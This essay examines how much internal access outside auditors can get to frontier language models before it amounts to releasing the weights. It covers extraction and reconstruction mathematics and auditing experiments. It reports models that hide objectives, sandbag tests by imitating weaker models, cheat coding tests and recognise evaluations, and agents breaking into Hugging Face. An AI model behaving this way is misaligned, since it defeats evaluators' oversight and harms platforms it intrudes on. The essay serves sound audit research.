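# How much of an AI model's internals outside auditors can see before it amounts to releasing the weights

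## What auditors ask to see and what would count as releasing the weights

A large language model is a program that continues text. It consists of an architecture, which specifies a series of calculations, and weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers used in those calculations and set by training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it or pass it on. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control, and customers use the models through an interface that returns text. Outside auditors, or evaluators, also work mostly from this text when they test the models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour.

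Some auditors now ask to see the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. These numbers depend on the weights, so someone with enough of them might be able to work out the weights or build another model that does the same job. A developer that shared that many would, in effect, have released the model. Statistical agencies have faced a similar problem. The published tables of the 2010 United States census contained enough detail to reconstruct the confidential records behind them.

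Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (May 2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, asks developers to give evaluators "intermediate activations", the internal numbers a model produces while processing a text. It also asks for "steerable endpoints", connections through which an evaluator can alter some of those numbers while the model runs. It requests this access because recent models can often tell a test from real use and may behave better during the test, sometimes without writing anything that shows they have recognized it. Apollo Research also wants outside evaluators to get access equivalent to whatever the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the evaluators do not need it. This could extend the request to gradients, which measure how strongly a chosen result responds to small changes in the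 model's numbers, because the European Union's Code of Practice for these models lists gradients among the things in-house testers may need.

Developers' core concerns about outside access include leakage of intellectual property and reverse engineering, according to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report that the British defence institute RUSI produced with Google's support. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, favour wider access but accept that activations and gradients make reverse engineering easier and might expose internal parameters. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full internal access on a closed model. Evaluators' access was improving, however. The evaluation group METR reports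 in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers.

The usual proposal for reconciling the two sides is structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this name to arrangements that let people use a model through a controlled interface without receiving the model itself. The leading example was OpenAI's early handling of GPT-3. Shevlane was mainly concerned with misuse by customers, but already suggested that academics could run interpretability tests on a private model through such an interface. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed special logins that would give researchers deeper access than paying users. To find out what these logins should offer,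 Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They recommended dedicated "research APIs" (an API is an interface for programs) with token scores, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning and stable model versions.

### The path of one token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and following one piece of text through a transformer shows where an auditor could look.

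The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an example from Bucknall and Trager, "computation" might become "com", "put" and "ation". The model then looks up each token in a table called the embedding to get a vector, which is a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is typically several thousand in a large model. An auditor could see these vectors, but they are weights, because each is a row of the embedding table. An auditor who looked up every token in the vocabulary would have copied the whole table.

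Next the vector passes through a stack of layers. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) describes the process as repeated refinement of the vectors within one shared space. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector they received:

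hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + attention result + feedforward result

A hidden state is the vector the model holds for one token position at one layer. An auditor could read the model's activations, which include the hidden states, the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each of the others) and the values of the hidden units inside the feedforward part. With permission to write as well as read, the auditor could also steer the model, which means adding a vector to a hidden state and watching the answer change. In a model with 50 layers and *d* = 8,000, the hidden states for one token contain 400,000 numbers, whereas a customer would receive one word-piece.

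After the last layer the model multiplies the final hidden state *h* by a matrix *W*, the output layer, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The products are the logits, *z* = *Wh*, the raw scores of all possible next tokens. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

A sampling algorithm picks one token according to these probabilities, the model appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. At this stage, an auditor could see the logits, the probabilities or their logarithms (log-probabilities), either for every possible token or only for the most likely few. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a complete list of log-probabilities determines the logits except for one unknown constant at each position.

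A gradient measures how much a chosen output would change if an earlier number in the calculation changed slightly. The auditor chooses the output, such as the log-probability that the model begins a refusal, and software computes the gradient by working backwards through the layers. The gradient with respect to a hidden state is a list of *d* numbers, while a single gradient with respect to the weights has one entry for every weight and is therefore as long as the model itself.

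### Levels of access

Evaluators sort these possibilities with terms from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as seeing only outputs, grey-box access as seeing some internals, and white-box access as full use of the system. Charnock and colleagues fill in the particulars:

| Depth | What the auditor can do |
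|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers, including raw chains of thought; try versions from different points in training, or versions without harmlessness training; switch safety filters on and off |
| Grey-box | Fine-tune the model on the auditor's own data; change the sampling algorithm; see log-probabilities, logits, input embeddings and inner activations; see how the safety filters respond |
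| White-box | See and change activations and logits in full; obtain gradients; fine-tune towards any objective the auditor specifies; test the safety filters directly |

Charnock and colleagues then combine depth of access with information about the model and time for the audit to form three access levels. AL1 provides black-box access, basic information such as the system prompt and the subjects that safety training covered, and at least 20 business days. AL2 adds fine-tuning, sampling control, log-probabilities, filter responses and a fuller account of the developer's own tests. AL3 adds the white-box methods, details of the training data, complete internal reports and more time. They think the leading developers can provide AL2 now and that it is unlikely to create serious security risks. They reserve AL3 for models with large jumps in ability, for cases where the decision to deploy depends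 on the result, and for when technical protections can support it.

The table of depths classes logits and inner activations as grey-box, but the levels used by Charnock and colleagues include them only at AL3, so an auditor with AL2 gets log-probabilities and no activations. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but put logits and selected activations at AL2, and the weights themselves at AL3. A developer who agreed to AL3 on their definition would be handing over the model, while the AL3 of Charnock and colleagues includes everything except the weights, and the dispute is about this difference.

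Casper and colleagues call the narrower version "de facto white-box" access. It lets an auditor run any process on the model indirectly, but not copy the parameters. A developer can easily build an interface with no option to download the parameters. But whether an auditor could copy them by collecting millions of activations is a mathematical question that the definition does not settle.

### Weights that no output can tell apart

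One complication arises before anyone can say what it would mean to recover the weights. Different weights can produce the same model. A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show this:

*f*(*x*) = 3·ReLU(2*x*) + 5·ReLU(*x* − 1)

ReLU is a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For *x* = 2, the hidden units hold 4 and 1, and the output is 3·4 + 5·1 = 17. Swapping the units, along with the weights into and out of each, changes the file that stores the network. The output is still 5·1 + 3·4 = 17, and it stays the same for every other *x* too, because the order of a sum makes no difference. Rescaling also changes the file but not the output. Doubling the weight into one unit and halving the weight out of it turns the term 3·ReLU(2*x*) into 1.5·ReLU(4*x*), which has the same value for every *x*.

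Changes like these, which alter the weights but not the network's behaviour, are called symmetries. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys them for many kinds of network. A layer with *d* hidden units has *d*! equivalent orderings, or 3,628,800 for ten units (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026). With ReLU, each unit also adds a scaling factor that anyone can choose freely, which is not the case for some other activation functions, such as tanh.

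Transformers have their own symmetries. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that the hidden units in the feedforward parts can swap places. Zhao and colleagues point out that in the standard form of attention, whole attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part) can also swap places, and factors can be moved between the matrices inside a head. *ARO* (2026) shows that rotating all the hidden states, as if turning the axes of a graph, leaves the model's output exactly the same, so long as the embedding, every layer and the output layer receive the matching rotation.

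So nobody can tell from outputs alone which of these versions is on the developer's server. An auditor who sees activations can rule some out. In the small network, hidden values of 4 and 1 rule out the swapped version, which would give 1 and 4, and the rescaled version, which would give 8 and 1. Knowing the exact version doesn't help someone who only wants a working model, because all the versions compute the same thing. A developer is no safer if a thief's copy lists the units in another order, so "the weights up to symmetries" is the sensible standard for exact recovery.

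### Four meanings of "equal to releasing the weights"

Exact recovery up to symmetries is the strictest of four things "releasing the weights" could mean. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) treats recovering every weight identically as a strawman, because input-output access can at best identify the family of equivalent networks that includes the original.

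A somewhat looser standard requires only a model that gives the same output on every possible input. The two standards are equivalent for certain networks. Zhao and colleagues report proofs that, under stated conditions, the behaviour of a feedforward tanh network determines its weights up to reordering and changes of sign. But two ReLU networks can behave identically even when no reordering or rescaling of units turns one into the other. For example, a ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 0 outputs 0 whether the constant added to its input is 0 or −1.

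Reproducing a model's behavior on every input is very hard in the worst case for an outsider who sees only its outputs. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that return zero almost everywhere and something else in one tiny region, which the outsider can find only by trial. If each input can take 256 values, as a pixel's brightness does, a network with only 30 hidden units can require on the order of 10²⁴ queries. Even with both sets of weights, testing whether two networks always agree is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. But the bound on queries assumes that the outsider sees only outputs. Jagielski and colleagues note that extraction becomes practical with additional information, such as measurements of the power a chip draws while it runs the network. Activations and gradients are also additional information, so a developer who grants access to them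 can no longer rely on that bound.

Many people who speak of stealing a model mean making a functional copy, which is a different model that does much the same as the original, whatever its weights. In the small network, for example, *f*(*x*) equals 11*x* − 5 for every *x* from 1 upwards, so a rival whose customers only ask about those inputs can serve them with that formula and no hidden units. The copy fails at *x* = 0, where it gives −5 and the original gives 0. Jagielski and colleagues measure a copy's success in two ways. Fidelity is the chance that the copy and the original agree, mistakes included, on an input drawn from a chosen range. Task accuracy is the chance that the copy is right. Both measures depend on which inputs one cares about. A copy that matched a model only on questions about attacking computer networks would be a poor product but might still be a serious security problem.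 Hurel and colleagues count a functional copy as model theft even when the thief obtained it by distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's outputs.

The last meaning concerns how much control the developer keeps. Shevlane observes that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. While the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can set rules for its use, monitor queries, ban people who break the rules and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. Once someone else has a copy, the developer cannot take it back, and the recipient can pass it on. The standard example is LLaMA, which Meta sent to approved researchers in 2023. Hurel and colleagues recount that the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A developer can also lose only part of its control. When an auditor tests a version without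 safety filters, the developer gives up one control but can still log every query and end the session.

Which of these meanings applies changes the verdict on one and the same event:

| Event | Weights up to symmetries | Same outputs on every input | Functional copy | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor works out the output layer and nothing else | In part | No | No | No |
| A rival trains a model on the answers until it handles most of the same tasks | No | No | Yes | Yes, over the copy |
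| Someone builds a network that always agrees with the original but has unrelated weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, over the copy |
| An approved researcher leaks the weights file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each of these meanings implies the next, but not the reverse. Someone who has the weights up to symmetries, and the hardware to run them, has a model with the same outputs. That model is also a functional copy, and the developer does not control it. How closely a copy should match the original also depends on the motive for making it. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish thieves, who want to avoid the cost of building a model, from attackers on reconnaissance, who want a replica on which to prepare attacks against the original. A thief may be satisfied with any copy that performs well, but an attacker on reconnaissance benefits from a close match, because an attack that works on the replica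 is then more likely to work on the original.

How much access a developer can grant auditors before it amounts to release depends heavily on what "release" means. If it includes making a functional copy possible, the text that every customer receives already contributes to it, and refusing activations to a few auditors helps only to the extent that activations would make copying faster or better. If it means revealing the weights themselves, text gives away comparatively little, and the main concern is how many token scores, activations and gradients an auditor collects and how precisely the interface reports them.

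## What auditors gain from seeing inside a model

Auditors can prove that a model can fail by finding one harmful answer, but they can't prove that it won't by collecting harmless ones, because there are far too many possible prompts to test. Casper and colleagues based their 2024 case against black-box audits on this asymmetry. They also warned that a developer who knows the test questions can fix the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault, and that a language model's explanation of its answer often doesn't match how it reached that answer.

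They argued that internal access would give auditors stronger tools. Gradients make the search for inputs that break a model much more efficient than trial and error. Fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on chosen examples, can bring back abilities that safety training has only hidden. Activations can also supply evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With prompts alone, the auditor can only collect examples. If no classifier can predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers.

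*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, because the results show how the system would behave in practice and the same test works on any model. It leaves open when auditors need more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) still said only that greater assurance would "likely" require deeper access, including activations and fine-tuning. Several experiments now allow a more definite answer.

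### Searching for a hidden objective

In a 2025 auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). A team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API failed, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). This suggests that deep access helps auditors, but the evidence comes from one model and one unsuccessful team, and it doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data.

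Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools one at a time. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B into 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions of each behaviour by instilling it with either sample conversations or documents describing it, and by using either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each tool, making ten guesses each time. An investigation succeeded if at least one guess was correct.

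With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. In this tool, a helper model wrote many openings of raw text, and the model under audit continued them outside the usual chat format. A similar tool that made the model write the user's next message reached 53.2%, and another that made it continue an answer whose first words the helper had chosen reached 51.6%.

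Tools that used activations did worse than all of these. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, five such tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering the models towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued these false leads.

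Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a few interpretable features, helped little on average but clearly helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 investigations with chat and in 8 with the features. Two of the prompting tools raised that to 15. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Part of the shortfall is therefore due to the investigator, and a more capable one might make better use of the same features.

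AuditBench did not test fine-tuning as a tool, but *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a restricted form worked on all seven AuditBench models that passed a screening. These were favourable cases, because the screening excluded the six of 13 candidates that did not clearly show their behaviour when prompted in the right way. Prompting without any clue can fail completely, as in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), where five prompting techniques never detected a planted loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom the model served.

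Good prompting can also make internal tools look better or worse than they are, because a model may reveal its behaviour in text. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. A model might, for example, break a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models explained their rule truthfully, a third gave a false explanation, and a third had no training in explaining it. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

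| What the agent received | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's own explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Also plain gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Also a refined gradient method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

Asking the model questions worked best when its answers were truthful and backfired when they were not. Gradients helped in every case, by about 3 to 6 points. Three other methods gave no reliable benefit: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which applies the output layer to hidden states from earlier layers), and circuit tracing (which follows the influence of features through the network). Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that gradients show which facts the decision depended on, whereas the other three methods mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt. The models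 had 2 billion parameters and artificial rules, so the size of the gain may not carry over to large models. Still, the experiment isolates a benefit of gradients that better questions could not supply.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest over this, staged by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. A red team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a kind of password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave odd habits to two of them to attract suspicion. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

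For the first 160 person-hours, the blue team could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models or use gradients. It judged one of the five models correctly. It also concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy, although Cedar was one of the two that underperformed. The red team had trained Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter model, to imitate the output probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter one, so Cedar's wrong answers looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model.

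The blue team had trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to tell honest statements from deceptive ones. The probes did give Cedar high deception scores on many tests, but the team did not trust them enough to act on the warning. On other models, the probes had reacted to double negatives. The red team had made those models use double negatives because it expected this effect, and the blue team had no clean way to correct for it.

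The team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, and the team's estimate of the probability that Cedar was underperforming rose from 25% to 96%. But the team's total improved to only two correct judgements out of five. The other underperforming model, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and the team ran out of time to train it on one. Training on other tasks did not improve Oak's hacking score, so the team wrongly became less suspicious of it. A later check showed that training on one example from the right task would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

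Honest models also improved sometimes, in one case by 10 points on a science test, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was underperforming on purpose. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning mainly for removing underperformance, which may be enough for an auditor who needs to know how dangerous a model could be. They caution that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than a model that decides for itself to underperform.

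Access to activations might replace some of this fine-tuning. Steering, which edits activations, failed to bring out hidden abilities in an earlier comparison, but *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that better-chosen edits work as well as fine-tuning does on password-locked models, and need no correct answers to train on. The edits did not transfer between models trained to underperform and models prompted to underperform, so an auditor who doesn't know why a model underperforms would have to try both kinds.

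### Changing a model to find its limits

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence for fine-tuning in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They assembled 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that should have lost knowledge of hazardous biology through one of eight unlearning methods. They then tried to recover that knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed activations or weights.

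Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also recovered at least as much as a separate prompt attack, which the UK AI Security Institute kept secret from the rest of the team, on 60 of them. The fine-tuning attacks used no more than 128 examples and 16 training steps. The unlearning method with the best overall score had reduced the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would score. The best prompt attack raised accuracy only to 28%, so an auditor with prompts alone would have reported that the knowledge was gone. The best attack on activations or weights raised accuracy to 66%.

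Two of the five prompt attacks used gradients to find effective wording. So on this model, an auditor who had gradients but could not fine-tune would still have missed nearly all of the hidden knowledge. How well changes to activations worked on a model also tended to predict how well prompt attacks would work on it.

Fine-tuning can recover capabilities that customers may not be able to reach. If a developer keeps the weights secret and sells no fine-tuning, the test result is a cautious upper estimate of what users might extract with prompts nobody has found yet. If the weights leak, the result measures the danger directly. Che and colleagues tested only one family of models, but *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected such attacks and the defences against them in a common toolkit, which makes wider tests easier.

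### Reading hidden states

Goyal and colleagues measured how much lie detection improves as an auditor sees more of a model. They trained small detectors on replies from four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, starting with the text of the reply, then adding a summary of its log-probabilities, and then hidden states from one layer after another. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5.

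Nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output, which raised the detectors' scores by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer and 100 labelled replies, the detectors scored 0.92, slightly better than with 3,000 replies and no hidden states (0.90). But they were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they had not trained on. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on the kinds they had trained on and 0.67 on others, and on two of the models they did no better than guessing for one kind. When such a detector rates a reply as unlikely to be a lie, that should reassure an auditor only about lies that resemble its training examples.

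The value of internals also depended on the task. Goyal and colleagues tried to catch a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. On small classifiers, detecting this was impossible from yes-or-no outputs alone, but seeing even the layer nearest the input helped. When they estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, extra queries helped much more than internal access.

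Developers already read hidden states when they assess their own models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the public report on the model's tests, includes white-box analyses. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the card, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the internals indicated that the model was considering whether it was being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic's tools also found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation.

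Auditors who saw only the model's text could have missed these findings, which address the worry that led Apollo Research to ask for activations. The findings are harder to check than the experiments on planted behaviours, because nobody has an independent way to confirm what a model privately considers. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether a tool that helps to find planted behaviours would help as much with behaviours that arise naturally.

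Outsiders cannot currently repeat Anthropic's analyses. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often rely on black-box access, while in-house teams may see everything. To repeat the analyses, outsiders would need activations from the same model and a sparse autoencoder trained on it, or the means to train one. Even serious incidents have not brought that access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, the only external investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, as Goyal and colleagues recount. The investigators had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

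### Which access has changed an audit's findings

The kinds of access below are ranked by how clearly each has changed auditors' conclusions. Training data is not ranked because the auditing game run by Marks and colleagues did not test it separately from the weights.

| Rank | Access | Best evidence | What the auditor needs to take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuning | Recovered knowledge that prompts missed (Che and colleagues) and exposed Cedar (Taylor and colleagues) | A test score before and after training |
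| 2 | Control over the prompt format | Raised success from 35.5% to 58.0% (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Text |
| 3 | Hidden states | Improved detection of familiar kinds of lie (Goyal and colleagues) | One score per reply |
| 4 | Gradients with respect to the input | Improved predictions when explanations were missing or false (Zhong and colleagues) | One score per fact in the prompt |
| 5 | Sparse autoencoder features | Decisive for a few models, little help on average (Sheshadri and colleagues) | A few labels |

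The top two methods are fine-tuning, which has worked best for finding out what a model can do, and better prompting, which has worked best for finding out what it tends to do. Sparse autoencoders may deserve to rank higher than they do in experiments with planted behaviours, since Anthropic, which knows its own models well, used sparse autoencoder features when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview.

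Most of these findings contain far less data than the internals they are computed from. In a model with hidden states of 8,000 numbers, a 500-token reply produces 4 million numbers at a single layer, which a lie detector reduces to one score. Goyal and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each reply and compressed them to 256 numbers per layer before passing them to their detectors. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the gradient scores for all ten decisions came to 100 numbers.

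But an auditor may have little reason to trust a single score. The blue team had correct scores for Cedar and set them aside because it couldn't tell what the probes were reacting to. Taylor and colleagues concluded afterwards that looking more closely at which tokens set off the probes could have given the team more confidence. For the 500-token reply, an auditor would need 500 scores instead of one, still a small fraction of the 4 million numbers in the hidden states.

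## How accurate answers add up to the secret records behind them

How much the scores reveal depends on both their number and what else the auditor has received. Statistical agencies ran into the same problem with tables of totals. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork and colleagues, 2026) gives a fictional example small enough to solve by hand.

A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The law forbids the statistical agency to reveal how many people any single firm employs, so the agency publishes only totals that cover two firms. With made-up staff numbers, they might look like this:

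| Published total | Firms it covers | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| A: beer businesses in North Bend | North Bend brewery and bottler | 17 |
| B: beer businesses in South Bend | South Bend brewery and bottler | 29 |
| C: breweries | Both breweries | 32 |
| D: bottlers | Both bottlers | 14 |
| E: publicly owned beer businesses | North Bend brewery, South Bend bottler | 21 |

Totals A to D look like four equations for four unknowns. But A + B and C + D both equal the county's total of 46, so any one of the four follows from the other three. If every firm has at least one employee, the North Bend brewery could still have anywhere from 4 to 16. Total E settles the matter. Adding C and E counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once, and subtracting B removes the South Bend firms:

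C + E − B = 32 + 21 − 29 = 24

So the North Bend brewery has 12 employees. Subtraction then gives 5 for the North Bend bottler, 20 for the South Bend brewery and 9 for the South Bend bottler.

Like the other totals, E covers two firms, so an agency that checked each total separately would have approved it. Publishing E as "20 to 24" instead of 21 would have helped only a little, because readers could still have worked out that the brewery had either 12 or 13 employees.

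### How inaccurate the answers must be

In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) worked out how much error prevents this kind of recovery. They treated a database as *n* secret bits, one per person, where 1 might mean that the person has a certain illness and 0 that they don't. A query selects a subset of people, and its exact answer is the sum of their bits. The system adds an error of at most *r* to each answer.

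Suppose the database covers five people and each answer can be off by 1 in either direction. An attacker asks four questions:

| How many of these people are ill? | Answer | Possible true numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Ann, Ben | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Ben, Cal, Dee | 1 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Cal, Eve | 0 | 0 or 1 |

At least three of the first four people are ill, but at most one of Ann and Ben is. So Cal and Dee are both ill, along with exactly one of Ann and Ben. The third answer allows at most two ill people among Ben, Cal and Dee, so Ben is not ill and Ann is. Because Cal is ill, the last answer means that Eve is not. Although all four answers were wrong by one, together they determine all five bits.

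The errors in this example happened to help the attacker, but an attacker who asked about all 32 possible subsets would need little luck. If each error were −1, 0 or 1 at random, the chance that any other set of bits fitted all the answers would be below 2%.

Dinur and Nissim's first theorem holds even if someone chooses the errors to mislead the attacker. If the attacker asks about every subset and every answer is within *r* of the true total, any set of bits that fits all the answers is wrong for at most 4*r* people. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof. Suppose a guess fits all the answers but wrongly assigns a 0 to some group of people. They all really have a 1, so the group's true total is its size, while its total according to the guess is zero. The attacker has asked about this group, and the answer was within *r* of both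 totals, so the group has at most 2*r* members. The same argument applies to the people wrongly assigned a 1, so the guess makes at most 4*r* mistakes altogether. Because the attacker asks about every subset, they don't need to know in advance which question will expose a bad guess.

With 1,000 people and errors of up to 50, the attacker would get at least 800 bits right. The errors must therefore grow in proportion to *n* to stop someone who can ask unlimited questions from recovering nearly all the bits, and counts that inaccurate are of little use. But the attack isn't practical, since it asks about every subset, and 1,000 people have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, a number with 302 digits.

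The second theorem describes a practical attack. The attacker asks about random subsets and needs only a number of questions proportional to *n*. The attacker then uses linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many constraints at once, instead of testing every possible guess. This method treats each secret as a number between 0 and 1, and the attacker rounds each result to 0 or 1.

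Suppose a guess is wrong about *m* people. A random subset will contain some people wrongly marked 0 and others wrongly marked 1. These mistakes partly cancel, but the guess's total for the subset is still typically off by about √*m*. With enough random questions, at least one will rule out any guess for which √*m* is well above *r*. Any remaining guess is therefore wrong about at most a constant multiple of *r*² people, so errors must be of order √*n* to prevent near-complete recovery. In a database of a million people, √*n* is 1,000. An agency could answer questions about groups of half a million people with errors of a few dozen, which most users would barely notice, and an attacker could still recover nearly every record.

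Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues report that the practical attack still works if a quarter of the answers are badly wrong. The subsets don't have to be truly random. Counts of people who share several ordinary characteristics, such as blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August, can be enough. Census tables consist of counts like these, and Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* that reconstruction works at the scale of a national census.

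The secrets can also be numbers instead of bits, such as the output-layer weights used to compute a logit. But in Dinur and Nissim's setting, the attacker knows which records go into each sum, while an auditor who sees only logits does not know the hidden state that multiplies the weights.

Errors large enough to stop reconstruction may still not protect people. For example, an agency could discard a random half of its records, compute every answer from the other half, and scale up the results. An attacker could only guess about the discarded people, but the answers might completely expose everyone else. Dinur and Nissim's results therefore give only the minimum error needed to protect privacy, and work on stronger guarantees led to differential privacy.

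### Judging answers together

A textbook by Dwork and Roth sums up these results as a "fundamental law of information recovery", which Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues quote: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy". To keep its records private, an agency can give a few precise answers or many rough ones, but not unlimited precise ones.

Answers can therefore be combined, even when they were given to different people. If two analysts each receive half of the totals needed to reconstruct the records, they can pool them. Two auditors with separate accounts at the same developer could do the same.

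Checking each answer alone therefore isn't enough. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (2020), by the same four authors, shows how an attacker could get around a ban on questions about small groups. In its example, the singer Billy Joel is client 2744 in a bank's database. The attacker asks how many clients numbered from 2000 to 3000 have a loan with status C, then repeats the question without client 2744. Both questions can cover a large group, but the difference between the answers shows whether Joel has a loan with status C. To catch this, the system would have to compare every new question with all the earlier ones.

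Refusing to answer a question can also reveal information. Suppose a system refuses whenever the answer would reveal whether a particular person is ill, and an analyst asks how many of Ann and Ben are ill. If the answer is 0 or 2, it would reveal the status of both, so the system refuses. If the answer is 1, the analyst can't tell which of them is ill, so the system answers. The analyst can therefore infer from a refusal that Ann and Ben have the same status, and anyone who already knows Ann's status learns Ben's. The system can avoid this only by deciding what to refuse without using the secret data.

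### An attack on a commercial query system

The startup Aircloak designed its Diffix system to let analysts ask unlimited questions about a confidential database and receive answers with only small errors. Diffix reused the same noise when a question was repeated, because an attacker could otherwise ask it many times and average out the noise. It also added a layer of noise for every condition in a query, to stop attackers from asking about random subsets. Someone who picked out 500 clients by listing their numbers would receive 500 layers, with a combined standard deviation of about 22. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of clients listed, as Dinur and Nissim's second theorem requires.

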